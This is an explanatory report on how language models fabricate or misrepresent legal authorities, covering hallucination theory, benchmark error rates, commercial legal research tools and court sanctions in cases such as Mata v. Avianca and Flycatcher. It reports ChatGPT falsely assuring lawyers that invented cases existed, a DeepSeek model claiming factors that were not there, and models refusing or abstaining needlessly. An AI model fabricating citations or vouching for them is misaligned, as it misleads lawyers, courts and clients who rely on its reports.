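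To test whether the "known" and "unknown" features affect behaviour, researchers altered them in a small chat model, Gemma 2 2B, and asked it 100 questions about unknown names. Strengthening the "unknown" feature made the model refuse almost every time, and it also refused a question about a well-known player. Removing that feature's pattern from the weights made refusals much rarer. Strengthening the "known" feature reduced refusals only slightly overall, but the model now made up an answer about Wilson Brown, whom it had previously declined to discuss. The "unknown" feature seems to work partly by reducing how much later parts of the model attend to the name, so that they retrieve fewer facts about it.

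The evidence has limits. The artificial changes were large, about twice the usual size of the activations, and the effects were weaker in the two larger models, Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B. The tests were only in English, according to *Entity recognition feature steering in Gemma 2 2B*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum. Anthropic's *Tracing the Thoughts of a Large Language Model* describes the tasks given to Claude as simple and cautions that the method reveals only part of what happens.

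These findings are also difficult to apply to case law because the questions in the experiments contained the name, so the model could react to it before answering. A lawyer who asks for authority on immigration bonds gives only a familiar topic. No unfamiliar case name can trigger a refusal until the model has written one, and by then the citation is half finished. Models may therefore invent cases more readily than facts about a named person, but the experiments did not test this.

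### Arguing without a basis

A model can also invent the connection between authorities when all of them are supplied. Zhang, Gray and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Faithfulness and Abstention*, tested this with CATO's three-step argument about trade secrets. They gave eight models a dispute and two precedents, each as a list of factors drawn from CATO's 26. In 30 of these sets, the dispute had no factor in common with either precedent. They instructed the models to respond in that situation with a fixed phrase about the lack of common factors and then stop.

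CATO would have had nothing to cite, and a person could see this by comparing two short lists, but the language models often made an argument anyway. The table also shows what share of the available factors each model used in 30 other sets where an argument was possible.

| Model | Stopped as instructed, out of 30 | Factors used when an argument was possible |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 26 | 85% |
| Qwen-QWQ-32B | 17 | 61% |
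| Llama 4 Maverick | 15 | 54% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B | 7 | 73% |
| Llama 3 70B | 1 | 78% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 0 | 69% |
| Llama 3 8B | 0 | 65% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0 | 42% |

Altogether, the models stopped in 66 of 240 attempts. A model's skill at building arguments did little to predict whether it would stop, since Llama 3 70B used more of the factors than any model except GPT-4o but stopped only once.

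Most of the baseless arguments used factors that were in the input, so checking each fact against the file would have found little wrong. The models' error was to present those facts as a reason to follow the precedent. In one case, the DeepSeek model wrote out the rule that it should stop if there were no common factors, then claimed two common factors that did not exist.

The study is small and used artificial cases. Another model, GPT-4.1, identified the factors in each argument, and the researchers only spot-checked its work. They also required models to use an exact phrase to stop, though they say that models rarely used a different one. The eight models date from 2025 or earlier, but newer ones have the same problem. In October 2026, Demir removed the correct holding from multiple-choice questions, and six language models still picked a wrong one in 38–86% of cases.

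### The request and the form of a citation

Zhang and colleagues at least told the models that there might be no argument to make. An ordinary request for authority doesn't include that warning. "Find a Sixth Circuit case holding that courts cannot review bond decisions" presupposes that the case exists. In briefs and opinions, a citation usually follows a legal claim like this one, and lawyers seldom write that they looked for support and found none. Training on such documents therefore gives a model few examples of that answer, which a careful researcher must sometimes give.

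Lawyers make a similar assumption when they ask a model to correct quotations. The Straits Times' *Courts cracking down on error-strewn AI-assisted legal briefs* (2026) describes a Louisiana lawyer whose clerk found fabricated quotations in a draft written with Claude. The lawyer asked Claude to correct them and filed the result without reading it. The judge found seven quotations that either did not appear in the cited decisions or misrepresented them.

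Letting a model decline to answer may not help much. Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday three times, telling it to respond only if it knew, and got three different wrong dates. In *Large Legal Fictions* (2024), Dahl and colleagues found that earlier models almost never abstained when asked whether a named case was real. Many did abstain when asked for a quotation, so the kind of request evidently matters.

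The fixed format of legal citations also makes them easier to invent. Damien Charlotin, a French lawyer who keeps a database of court documents containing AI hallucinations, told AFP that citations and legal arguments "are always formatted in the same way", which gives a model a template to fill in. False citations are then hard to spot, because they look just like real ones and no lawyer knows every case.

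Kalai and colleagues' bound applies to any system fitted to the distribution of language, whether or not it works one word at a time. They would therefore not put too much weight on the wording of the request, even when it gives the model an opening that it cannot truthfully complete. A better prompt may change how often a model guesses, but it cannot supply a case that the model never learned.

### How far the theory reaches

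Hallucination is not inevitable, according to Kalai and colleagues, although some writers conclude from arguments like these that it is. A program with a fixed list of answers and a calculator, which otherwise replies "I don't know", would never hallucinate. Their bound is informative only for calibrated models, and post-training can make a model less calibrated, so the bound does not strictly apply to the chatbot that a lawyer uses. They also cite theorems by Kleinberg and Mullainathan and by Kalavasis and colleagues, which show that, for many kinds of language, a model that goes beyond its training text must either produce some invalid statements or leave out some valid ones. In legal research, an extreme way to avoid invalid statements would be to build a tool that cites only a few hundred famous cases.

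The theory explains fabricated citations better than misrepresented authorities. Whether *Loomis* lets a judge set a prison term by the risk score is a yes-or-no question, so there is one right answer and one wrong one. The ratio |V|/|E| is therefore 1, and the first bound cannot exceed zero, which means it does not predict any errors. Kalai and colleagues have a separate theorem for multiple-choice questions, but it depends on how well models of a given type can classify the answers, which has to be tested for legal holdings.

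The theory also counts all errors equally, so a wrong page number for a real case counts as much as a case that does not exist. Magistrate Judge Gorenstein treated the two differently in *Jimenez-Fogarty*. The theory also gives only a minimum error rate. Its proof assumes that the training text has no errors and that each fact can be written in only one way, but a Wisconsin case can have both a reporter citation and the state's own number. Kalai and colleagues expect more errors where these assumptions fail.

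Retrieval helps because the model can draw on cases it did not learn in training. It does not remove the incentive to guess when the search finds nothing useful. Demir cites a study in which commercial legal tools with retrieval still hallucinated on 17–33% of queries.

Training a model to abstain can work too, as GPT-4o's 26 out of 30 suggests, but it is easy to overdo. The most cautious system in Demir's tests, which returns probabilities for given options and writes no text, wrongly abstained on 26.2% of the questions that did have a correct answer. More reasoning does not reliably help either. Demir cites AbstentionBench, a test built from twenty datasets, in which training models to reason sometimes made them worse at abstaining. How cautious a legal tool should be depends on how much harm each kind of mistake does. After a needless refusal, a lawyer has to do a search, while a wrong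 citation can end up in a filing. Demir knows of no estimate of how many needless searches would be as bad as one wrong citation.

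## How often do models get the law wrong?

Kalai and colleagues' theory predicts that language models will make errors, but not how many a lawyer will find in a draft brief. Researchers have measured error rates from about 1% to 88%, and much of this variation comes from differences in what they counted as an error.

### Five kinds of citation error

*Who Checks the Citations?* (Liu, Stammbach and Henderson, 2026) sorts the errors into five types, based on what American courts have found in filings. The table gives a real example of each.

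| Type | Example |
|---|---|
| Non-existent citation | A plaintiff without a lawyer in *Sims v. Souily-Lefave* cited "Graham v. Nyquist (1974)". There is no such case. |
| Case name mismatch | A lawyer in *Bevins v. Colgate-Palmolive* cited "Tinch v. Video Indus. Servs." with the Westlaw number 2019 WL 1396975. That number belongs to *Dolberry v. Jakob*. |
| Incorrect pincite | A brief in *Gametek v. Zynga* cited page 67 of a volume of Supreme Court decisions when the passage was on page 68. |
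| Verbatim misquote | The plaintiff in *Harris v. Take-Two* quoted *Chambers v. NASCO* on courts' "inherent power to police themselves". The quotation is not in the decision. |
| Content misrepresentation | A lawyer in *Jakes v. Youngblood* cited *Blackwell v. Eskin* for the rule that a plaintiff must show the precise content and origin of a defamatory statement. The case has nothing on identifying a speaker's words in a complaint. |

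The wrong page number in *Gametek* was a human mistake, one of more than ten that Liu and colleagues found in appeal briefs filed between 2012 and 2021, before ChatGPT existed. Another brief quoted "jurisdiction over all" where the source has "jurisdiction of all". Neither mistake would mislead a judge about the law, but the claim about *Blackwell* could.

A database search exposes the first two types, but finding the other three requires reading the decision. Checking a pincite also requires the official page numbers, which free databases sometimes lack. The types can overlap, as they did in the government's citation of "Taylor v. Hott".

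### Eight generations of ChatGPT

Liu and colleagues tested whether newer models invent fewer cases by giving the same 92 drafting tasks to eight ChatGPT models, from the first GPT-3.5 model to GPT-5.1. Each had been the default in the free version of ChatGPT at some point between late 2023 and late 2025. People without a lawyer are likely to use these models, as are many lawyers.

The researchers wrote the prompts by working backwards from real filings that contained AI hallucinations. In one prompt, a woman objects to a recommendation that she pay the court's filing fee. The prompt lists her reasons, such as a joint bank account she cannot freely spend from, and tells the model to "cite relevant cases to support the objection".

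The eight models produced over 8,000 case citations. The researchers looked them up in CourtListener, a free collection of American court opinions, and in Westlaw. They counted a citation as hallucinated if it led to no real case or if the name did not match the volume and page. For example, one model cited "In re Grand Jury Subpoenas, 995 F.2d 348", but the case on that page is *Malcolm v. National Gypsum Co.*

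The GPT-3.5 models hallucinated about 25% of their citations. The rate fell to 1.23% with the best GPT-4o release of mid-2024, then rose to 6.57% with GPT-5.1, more than five times the GPT-4o rate. Chance alone would produce a gap this large between GPT-4o and GPT-5.1 only about once in a thousand such experiments (p = 0.001).

These rates are lower bounds because they cover only the first two types of error. A real case with the right name and number passed even if the model misquoted it or cited it for something it does not hold. The experiment did not measure how often these models misrepresent authorities.

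However, the prompts came from filings that had already gone wrong, so they may be harder than ordinary drafting tasks. The newest model tested was a free one from late 2025, so the results do not cover models released in 2026.

Checking has also become more work because newer models put more citations in each document and cite less famous cases. The median case cited by GPT-3.5 had itself been cited more than 500 times, compared with 105 times for one GPT-4o model. A lawyer may recognise a landmark decision from memory but will have to look up an obscure one. Obscure cases can make a better argument, though, since they may be closer to the facts of the dispute.

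The obscurity of the cited cases does not fully explain the errors. Rarely cited cases should be harder for a model to learn, yet the GPT-4o models cited the least famous cases and had the lowest hallucination rate. Liu and colleagues do not establish why the rate rose again.

### The chance that a brief contains a bad citation

A rate of 1.23% sounds low, but a brief usually cites many cases. If each citation has the same chance p of being bad, and one error makes another neither more nor less likely, then the chance that a brief with n citations has at least one bad one is

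1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If each citation has a 1.23% chance of being wrong, independently of the others, the chance of at least one error in a list of 20 is 1 − 0.9877²⁰, or about 22%. At 6.57%, it is 1 − 0.9343²⁰, or about 74%. With 40 citations, the chances rise to about 39% and 93%.

The assumption that citation errors are independent is doubtful. A model may get every citation right on a familiar subject but invent several when asked to support a point with little case law. It may also cite an invented case again later in the same document.

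Such clustering concentrates bad citations in fewer briefs without changing their average number. In an extreme case, a model might have an error rate of 65.7% on one brief in ten and make no errors in the rest. Its overall rate would still be 6.57%, but only about 10% of its briefs would contain a bad citation. The 22% and 74% are therefore better read as upper estimates for these two error types.

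### The first large test of chatbots

The best-known figures come from an older paper, *Large Legal Fictions*, which tested ChatGPT 4, ChatGPT 3.5, Google's PaLM 2 and Meta's Llama 2 on random samples of cases from the three levels of federal court. The easiest questions were whether a case was real, which court decided it and who wrote the opinion. Harder ones covered its holding or its relationship to another precedent. The models hallucinated on between 58% (ChatGPT 4) and 88% (Llama 2) of the questions.

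For simple questions, Dahl and colleagues compared the answers with court records. For more complex ones, they looked for contradictions between a model's answers, since two contradictory answers cannot both be right. The second method avoids reading thousands of opinions but misses any error that a model repeats.

Liu and colleagues later showed how much it can miss. They took 300 of the holdings that the models had stated and checked each one by hand in Westlaw. The contradiction test had flagged 185 as hallucinated, but only 42 of the 300 turned out to be right. At least 73 of the 115 unflagged answers were therefore wrong too. (This is not an error rate for the models, because the researchers had deliberately favoured unflagged answers when choosing the 300.)

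The models also tended to accept false premises. *Hallucinating Law* (2024), the Stanford Institute for Human-Centered AI's summary of an earlier version of the study, gives the example of a user asking why Justice Ginsburg dissented in *Obergefell*, the Supreme Court's decision on same-sex marriage. She did not dissent, but a model might explain why she did. GPT-3.5 was particularly prone to this. Llama 2 rejected more false premises but sometimes denied that real cases existed.

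### Research tools sold to lawyers

Legal database companies offered retrieval as the solution. Magesh, Surani and colleagues (2024), in *Hallucination-Free?*, quote Casetext on "eliminating" hallucinations and LexisNexis on "hallucination-free" legal citations. They tested these claims on Lexis+ AI, from LexisNexis, and on two Thomson Reuters products, Westlaw AI-Assisted Research and Ask Practical Law AI. They preregistered the study, recording their plan before they saw any results. According to Stanford HAI's *AI on Trial*, they wrote over 200 open-ended legal questions.

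Retrieval reduced hallucinations, but not enough to justify the advertising. The three products still hallucinated on 17% to 33% of the questions. LLRX's *What the Science Says About Hallucinations in Legal Research* (2026), an article in an online legal research journal, gives rates of 17% for Lexis+ AI, 33% for Westlaw and 43% for GPT-4, the general chatbot tested for comparison.

LexisNexis's phrase covers only citations, so a tool could fit it and still describe real cases wrongly. A public defender interviewed for *How Can AI Augment Access to Justice?* (2025) had seen this problem in both companies' tools. A tool asked whether Missouri recognises temporary insanity as a defence might answer that the state's courts are split and cite a case as setting conditions for the defence. But the lawyer said that when you read the case, it does not say that.

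LLRX's *"Hallucinations" by West & Lexis AI?* (2026) advises caution about these figures because the study appears to have tested older versions of the products. But lawyers still get into trouble with such tools. Demir mentions a federal court that in October 2026 reviewed filings whose author had taken legal propositions from a Westlaw AI tool without checking them.

A newer paper, *Benchmarking Legal RAG* (Afane, Hariri and colleagues, 2026), covers a different task. It tested the tools that Westlaw and LexisNexis sell for comparing the laws of all 50 states, using 1,647 yes-or-no questions about unemployment insurance. The correct answers came from a survey by lawyers at the US Department of Labor. Westlaw's tool scored 58% and Lexis+ AI scored 64%, while answering "yes" to every question would have scored 50%.

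Westlaw's tool found 91% of the laws that existed, but half of its "yes" answers were wrong. For instance, it answered that Alaska may deduct food-stamp debts from unemployment benefits, and cited sections that grant no such power. Lexis+ AI gave fewer false positives but found only 29% of the laws. When the researchers asked it 24 questions about three states at a time instead of all 50, 12 answers changed and accuracy rose from 66% to 83%.

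Some of the researchers had helped to build a competing tool, STARA, which scored highest, at 83%. They checked its apparent false positives by hand and found that in 135 of 181 cases STARA was right and the government lawyers had missed a law. This and other corrections raised its score to 92%. The researchers did not review the commercial products as fully. On the three questions where they checked all the tools, only 5 of Westlaw's 47 apparent false positives proved correct, as did 3 of 8 for Lexis+ AI, so a full review would probably not have raised Westlaw's score much. The researchers also had to cut the background they gave Westlaw to fit its 300-character limit on queries, although paying customers face the same limit.

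There appears to be no 2026 test of these products by researchers who have no competing tool, and no independent count of how often the newest general models invent citations when drafting. Demir's October 2026 experiments tested a different task, choosing among given holdings. The field also depends heavily on one group, since Daniel Ho of Stanford co-authored *Large Legal Fictions*, *Hallucination-Free?* and *Benchmarking Legal RAG*. The review *From Process to Evidence* (2026) finds that evaluations are slow to appear even though the products change quickly.

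### The same problem in different places

Accuracy also depends on which court decided a case and when. In the early version of Dahl and colleagues' study, which did not include GPT-4, models made more errors about trial courts than about the Supreme Court. Among the federal appeal courts, they did best on the influential Second and Ninth Circuits, which include New York and California, and worst on circuits in the middle of the country. They also did worse on the Supreme Court's oldest and newest decisions. These results fit the theory that models learn often-discussed cases better, though the researchers did not have access to the training data.

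In *Place Matters*, Curran, Sporne and colleagues (2025) compared how accurately models state the law in three countries. They started from people's problems because statute books differ too much in size and subject to compare directly. They took 100 Reddit requests for legal advice on housing, work, family, and crime and traffic, and removed details that revealed the location. They then gave each problem to GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro three times, saying it had arisen in Los Angeles, London or Sydney, and asked for a law that applied and a summary of it. Two lawyers checked the 900 responses against the actual laws.

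| Place | Any error | Major error |
|---|---|---|
| Los Angeles | 45% | 24% |
| London | 55% | 37% |
| Sydney | 61% | 46% |

Citing the wrong subsection could count as a minor error, while summarizing a different rule was a major one. For example, when asked what happens if a defendant flees before a final court date, one model cited a New South Wales provision on challenging the cancellation of parole.

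Error rates in the Sydney answers varied widely by statute. The models cited Australia's national employment statute, the Fair Work Act, 33 times and made errors in 39% of those answers. They cited the New South Wales statute on renting homes 32 times and got it wrong every time. The models may do better on the Fair Work Act because more people write about a national law. Another possible factor is how widely the law is spread across statutes. California puts much of its law into a few large codes, while the London answers drew on 78 different laws. Curran and colleagues did not test either explanation.

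The error rate also depends on the kind of source. In *Expert Evaluation of LLM's Open-Ended Legal Reasoning on the Japanese Bar Exam* (2026), an annotator checked every mention of a law or precedent in models' essay answers and judged 66.9% of those of precedents to be hallucinated, compared with 14.8% of those of laws. A user in a country whose law is mostly in codes may therefore see fewer errors than an American rate suggests, although the Sydney tenants would be a counterexample.

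### Why the rates cannot be ranked

Placed side by side, these results look like a league table, but each row measures something different.

| Study | What the rate is a share of | What counts as an error | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues | Case citations in drafted documents | No such case, or the name and number do not match | 1.23% to about 25% |
| *Large Legal Fictions* | Questions about random federal cases | A false answer, or answers that contradict each other | 58–88% |
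| Magesh and colleagues | Legal research questions | A false answer, or one that its source does not support | 17–33% |
| Curran and colleagues | Answers to everyday legal problems | Any inaccuracy in the reference or summary | 45–61% |
| Afane and colleagues | Yes-or-no questions on state law | A wrong answer | 36–42% |

The error rate depends heavily on what counts as an error. Only 0.5% of the answers that Curran and colleagues collected named a law that does not exist, but 54% contained some error.

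Error rates also depend on whether a study counts citations or answers. At GPT-5.1's rate of 6.57% per citation, an answer with three citations would have about an 18% chance of containing a bad one, if the errors were independent. Question difficulty varies between studies as well. GPT-4 hallucinated on 58% of the questions in *Large Legal Fictions* but on 43% of those in *Hallucination-Free?*, so comparing Lexis+ AI's 17% with the 58% would exaggerate the benefit of retrieval. The comparison with 43% is fairer because both systems were tested on the same questions.

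A measured hallucination rate can depend largely on the database used to check citations, even when the answers and the definition of a hallucination stay the same. Ovcharov (2026), in *Citation Grounding Measures the Oracle*, asked four commercial models 100 questions about Ukrainian law and used a program to check whether the statute articles they cited appeared in a database of citations from court decisions. When the database covered about 33,000 decisions, 15–21% of the citations seemed to be hallucinated. Ten weeks later, the database covered 58 million decisions, and the rate for the same answers was 0.1–1.1%.

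All 54 articles that the smaller database had flagged as nonexistent were real. Claude Haiku 4.5 also fell from first place to third among the models, though 100 questions were too few to rank any two of them reliably. Ovcharov, who works for a legal AI company and was correcting his own earlier paper, notes that the mistaken 15–21% had seemed to confirm the 17–33% reported by Magesh and colleagues. Even a correct figure would not have been comparable with theirs, because his was a percentage of citations and theirs was a percentage of answers.

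American databases have gaps too. Liu and colleagues found that CourtListener lacked 2,854 of the 27,949 distinct citations in a set of appeal briefs, or about 10%. Without their second search, in Westlaw, they might have counted real cases cited by ChatGPT as inventions.

*Legal LLM Hallucination Should Be Evaluated as Failure of Legal Warrant* (2026) argues that researchers should instead measure whether each authority supports the claim attached to it, given the court, the date and the stage of the case. This would be closer to what a judge needs to know, but it would be slow because someone with legal training has to read the sources. Readers may also disagree. Curran and colleagues had two lawyers label the same 201 answers, and their agreement scored 0.66 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance.

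## What has gone wrong in court filings?

Roberto Mata sued the airline Avianca, claiming that a serving cart had struck his knee on a flight in 2019. Avianca replied that he had sued too late. In 2023 his lawyers answered with a brief that relied on decisions such as "Varghese v. China Southern Airlines". At least six of these decisions did not exist, according to the entry on *Mata v. Avianca* in Charlotin's database, *AI Hallucination Cases*. The lawyers had used ChatGPT for research because their legal database subscription gave them little access to federal cases.

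Neither Avianca's lawyers nor Judge P. Kevin Castel could find the decisions, so the judge ordered Mata's lawyers to produce copies. ChatGPT responded to them that the cases "indeed exist" and were available on Westlaw and LexisNexis. They then filed copies of the opinions, which ChatGPT had also generated. Castel fined the two lawyers and their firm $5,000 and ordered them to write to their client and to each judge whose name appeared on an invented opinion. He found bad faith largely because the lawyers had defended the cases after the court questioned them. He also dismissed the suit because Mata had sued too late.

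UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) calls Mata the first high-profile instance, but it was not the first. Charlotin lists a lawyer whom Brazil's electoral court fined in April 2023 for a submission co-written with ChatGPT, and a self-represented man who cited fictitious authorities to a Western Australian appeal court that May.

### What the database records

The database grew from 149 decisions in June 2025 to 690 by mid-December, according to eDiscovery Today's *AI Hallucinations Cases Are Not Slowing Down, They're Speeding Up…A Lot* (2025). Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025) gives a total of about 712 at the end of December, about 90% of them from 2025. By June 2026 there were about 1,600 from 35 countries, according to The Straits Times. Demir cites the newest figure, 2,203, in October 2026; 1,264 of those decisions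 date from 2026.

By those last numbers, 939 of the listed decisions date from before 2026, but the list had only about 712 at the end of 2025. Contributors must have added more than 200 older decisions since then, and the total for 2026 will probably grow in the same way.

The United States accounts for most of the entries, with 1,116 in June, followed by Canada with 173, Australia with 74 and Britain with 59. A country's total depends partly on who is looking for cases. *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker* (Lee, 2026) reached 100 British entries in late October. Lee, a barrister, knew of only two or three in February 2025.

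The most detailed breakdown comes from Vaquill AI, a company that sells legal data and so has a commercial interest in the problem. It downloaded the database on 12 October 2026 and counted 1,492 American entries. People representing themselves appear in 885 of these (59%) and lawyers in 587 (39%). The number involving lawyers rose from 4 in 2023 to 14 in 2024, 207 in 2025 and 361 in roughly the first nine months of 2026. In Lee's British collection, 64% of entries concern people or companies without a lawyer, 18% concern lawyers, and the rest are mixed or unclear.

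For most of the American lawyers, nobody recorded which program they had used.

| Tool in the 587 American entries involving lawyers | Entries |
|---|---|
| "Implied" or "Unidentified" | 466 |
| ChatGPT or another GPT model | about 57 |
| A product sold to lawyers, such as CoCounsel, Westlaw or Lexis | roughly 30–40 |
| Claude | 14 |
| Copilot | 6 |
| Gemini | 5 |
| Perplexity | 3 |

Some entries in the table name more than one tool. The Straits Times takes the data to suggest that specialised legal tools are more reliable than general chatbots. The table cannot support that without figures for how many lawyers use each kind. ChatGPT may lead simply because it has the most users.

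Invented citations are the most common error, followed by misrepresented precedents and false quotations, according to Social Science Space's *a status check on hallucinated case law incidents* (2026), which covers entries up to mid-December 2025. Its list of tools includes Grammarly, so even a program many people use for proofreading can cause errors. One decision often involves several types of error, and the entry on Mata lists ten fabricated cases, one false quotation and seven misrepresentations. Demir reports that 933 of the 2,203 decisions, or 42%, involve a real authority cited for something it does not support. The true share in filings may be higher, because this error is harder to catch.

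### What such a count can show

Charlotin's list includes decisions in which a court found or implied that a party had relied on hallucinated material, and a few in which someone alleged AI use but nobody confirmed it. The order in *Daghra v. Hinkley*, which involved a "likely" AI citation and no sanction, would fit this definition. An entry therefore does not prove that a lawyer used AI or that the court punished anyone. Vaquill AI found a professional sanction in only 116 of the 587 entries on American lawyers. The list also depends on readers to send in decisions.

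The number of entries is the product of several quantities that nobody has measured:

entries = F × a × e × d × r

- F is the number of filings.
- a is the share of filings written with a language model.
- e is the share of those that contain a false authority.
- d is the share of those that a court notices and writes about.
- r is the share of such decisions that reach the database.

Suppose, hypothetically, that lawyers and litigants use a model to write 10% of a million filings, and that 5% of those contain a false authority. If courts discuss 10% of the bad filings in their decisions, and 80% of those decisions reach Charlotin, he will have 400 entries. If the use of models then doubles and courts become twice as likely to notice errors, he will have 1,600 entries, four times as many, even though the error rate, e, is still 5%.

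Better detection probably explains part of the real increase. eDiscovery Today doubts that it explains all of it, since better searches should also have found many cases from 2023 and 2024. The American figures for lawyers in those years are still tiny, which supports that doubt. But a judge who missed a false citation in 2023 wrote nothing about it, so there is no decision to find now.

The count shows that the problem is widespread and persists three years after Mata. False authorities also turn up in ordinary disputes. Among American entries involving lawyers, contract cases are the most common (135), followed by tort (76) and civil rights (68). The count doesn't show what share of AI-assisted filings contain such errors, or whether lawyers make fewer of them than people who represent themselves.

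### Asking the program to check itself

Mata's lawyers trusted ChatGPT to confirm its own citations. In the Louisiana case of May 2026, a lawyer made a similar mistake when he had Claude correct the quotations his clerk had found to be false. The brief sought to keep evidence out of a personal injury case. Judge Jerry Edwards Jr. fined him $1,000 and ordered him to take a three-hour course, but still granted part of the motion, as The Straits Times reports.

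The second request gives a model without a search tool no new information about the law. The new quotation may even look better, because the model can use the criticism to avoid the flaws that exposed the first one.

A lawyer can make this mistake even when using several programs. In February 2026 Judge Katherine Polk Failla, in *Flycatcher Corp. Ltd v. Affable Avenue LLC*, described how Steven Feldman had prepared a brief for a company accused of trademark infringement. He found cases through Google and a research service with AI features, then ran the brief through three rounds of AI review. He never checked the citations himself, and 14 of the 60 cases did not exist.

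Joel MacMull, a lawyer for another defendant, noticed the errors in June 2025 and gave Feldman a chance to withdraw the brief. Feldman asked MacMull to check the new draft. When the judge demanded an explanation, Feldman filed one that compared lawyers to the scribes of ancient Assyria and attributed a sentence from a law firm's web page to the Mata decision. In August, with a hearing on sanctions already scheduled, he submitted a reply brief that cited "Himmelstein v. Comcast", another invented case. His opponents had correctly cited the real case, *Himmelstein v. Matthew Bender*, in their brief, and so had Feldman in an earlier letter.

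Feldman suggested that the AI checkers had introduced the errors into the first brief. Failla found this incoherent and concluded that AI had generated the citations. She struck out his client's filings and entered default judgment, so the client lost without a decision on its defences. A judge may do this only in extreme cases, after weighing matters such as bad faith, harm to the other side and whether lesser penalties would work. She wrote that Feldman "was not dissuaded by Court orders or the threat of sanctions", in a passage reprinted in The Volokh Conspiracy's *Lawyer's Repeated Filings with AI Hallucinations Lead to Default Judgment Against Client* (2026).

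### When nobody on either side reads the cases

The adversarial system worked in Flycatcher, if slowly, because another party's lawyer caught the errors. That check failed in *Withers v. City of Aberdeen*, a case in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Mississippi. Tom Withers, a Louisiana lawyer, was suing the city over unpaid legal fees. The city's briefs cited four cases that did not exist, and his brief cited two. Neither side noticed the other's fake cases, and Judge Sharion Aycock found them when she tried to look up the authorities.

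Each side had an out-of-state lawyer who wrote the briefs and a local lawyer who allowed them to be signed without checking the authorities. Withers's out-of-state lawyer had used a drafting program called First Drafts. The city's out-of-state lawyer had used research software. She said its makers had built it for the states where her firm usually practised, which did not include Mississippi. Her firm's written policy required her to verify the software's output.

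The city's lawyer pointed out that her statements of the law were correct even though the cases she cited were not. Aycock gave her no credit for this, adopting the words of another court that had called such an outcome "a stroke of pure luck". That seems right as a matter of discipline, because a lawyer who has not read any authority does not know whether her statement is correct, and the judge still has to find out. This reasoning applies less to the client, who may deserve to win on the real law.

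In June 2026 Judge Aycock barred the two authors from her court for two years and fined them $2,500 and $3,500. She ordered the local lawyers to pay $1,000 each and leave the case. She had already cancelled the March trial.

English courts have also had difficulty with lawyers who pass on unchecked material. The High Court considered two such cases together in *Ayinde v. Haringey* (2025). In *Ayinde*, a housing claim, a barrister had cited five non-existent cases. In *Al-Haroun v. Qatar National Bank*, a solicitor had relied on his client's research. Lee writes in *AI Hallucinations and the Discipline of Legal Authority* that the court stressed leadership, training and regulation across the profession as well as individual responsibility.

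A more recent English case suggests that a lawyer can pick up an invented citation without opening a chatbot. *AI 'hallucinations' in court?* (2026), by guestposter on the blog The Cedar Lounge Revolution, quotes a Guardian report from November about a senior crown prosecutor who cited an imaginary case to the High Court. The newspaper understood that the case had come from an AI response generated during an internet search. Two judges called her explanation "unsatisfactory".

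### Whether sanctions deter

In American federal courts, Rule 11, which makes lawyers answerable for the legal claims they file, limits a sanction to what is enough to deter the offender and others in a similar position. Judges have little evidence about how severe a sanction must be to do that.

Some offenders have continued after apologising or being penalised. Withers's out-of-state lawyer apologised to Aycock on 20 January 2026, then filed two more documents with AI errors in a Louisiana bankruptcy court in March. In New York, a judge penalised a plaintiff and its lawyer in September 2025 and restricted the plaintiff's further motions. National Law Review's *Three Strikes and You're Out* reports that the plaintiff nevertheless filed many new ones, nearly all with signs of AI fabrication. The plaintiff's April 2026 brief opposing sanctions also contained hallucinated citations.

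Training has not reliably prevented misuse either. The city's lawyer in *Withers* had attended several courses that covered AI. According to Charlotin's summary of *Billups v. Louisville Municipal School District*, a Mississippi case from December 2025, the court found five other cases in which the same firm or attorney had admitted misusing AI, despite training.

These examples show that warnings can fail, but not how often. The database does not record lawyers who read about Mata and start checking their citations. The rise in entries on American lawyers, from 207 in 2025 to 361 by October 2026, does not show whether warnings work either. If lawyers' use of the programs tripled, the count could have risen even if sanctions had cut the error rate. A fair test would compare error rates in similar filings before and after a court became stricter, including filings that nobody had challenged.

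The penalties are probably a weak deterrent. Vaquill AI found a dollar amount in 158 of the entries on American lawyers, with a median of $3,000, although this mixes fines with awards of costs. Suppose that one unchecked brief in five contains a false case and that courts catch a third of these. The expected penalty for an unchecked brief is then 0.2 × 0.33 × $3,000, or about $200. Checking every authority in a long brief could easily cost more than that in a lawyer's time. The calculation leaves out damage to the lawyer's reputation and the risk of suspension, which may matter more than the fine. But penalties can deter only lawyers who have thought about the risk, and some evidently haven't.

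Courts also tend to punish dishonesty more severely than the original mistake. The federal appeal court for the Fifth Circuit fined a lawyer $2,500 in *Fletcher v. Experian* (2026) and wrote that she would probably have received a lighter sanction if she had been more forthcoming. In *Dec v. Mullin*, a lawyer cited two non-existent cases and a false quotation that he had copied from another brief. The Seventh Circuit gave him only an admonishment because the error was unintentional, he was contrite and the law was undisputed, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Seventh Circuit Addresses Counsel's Obligations When AI-Generated Hallucinations Appear* (2026). This leniency encourages lawyers to own up before a court relies on a false case, but it also means that a lawyer who is prepared to apologise risks less by not checking citations.

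Sanctions probably have the least effect on people who represent themselves. They have no law licence to lose, they may have little money, and most will never have read an order sanctioning someone else for false citations. They account for 59% of the American entries, so deterring every lawyer would still leave much of the problem.

### Who pays for the checking

A model can write 60 citations in a few minutes. At two minutes each, someone else needs two hours to check whether the cases exist, and much longer to read them. The opponent bears this burden first. MacMull reported Feldman's brief in June 2025, and in October 2026 Failla ordered Feldman to pay $38,877.59 in fees and costs, according to Greenberg Traurig's *From Hallucination To Sanctions* (2026). By then, Feldman had given the lawyers who uncovered the errors the "runaround" when they tried to collect directly, according to Law360's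 *Atty With False AI Citation Filings Ordered To Pay $39K*.

Opponents may also not recover all their legal costs. Law360's *AI Mishap Has Judge Questioning 'Our Collective Character'* describes a lawyer who filed three documents with fictitious or inaccurate citations in a Massachusetts insurance dispute. The judge removed him from the case and made him pay his opponents' legal costs, up to $10,000.

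In *Dec v. Mullin*, the Seventh Circuit said it was also troubled, to a lesser degree, that the other side's lawyers had missed the errors, but it did not impose a duty to audit an opponent's brief. Such a duty would catch more false cases, but it would make honest parties pay for checks that the brief's author should have done. Careful opponents already check, because they might lose if a false case goes unnoticed.

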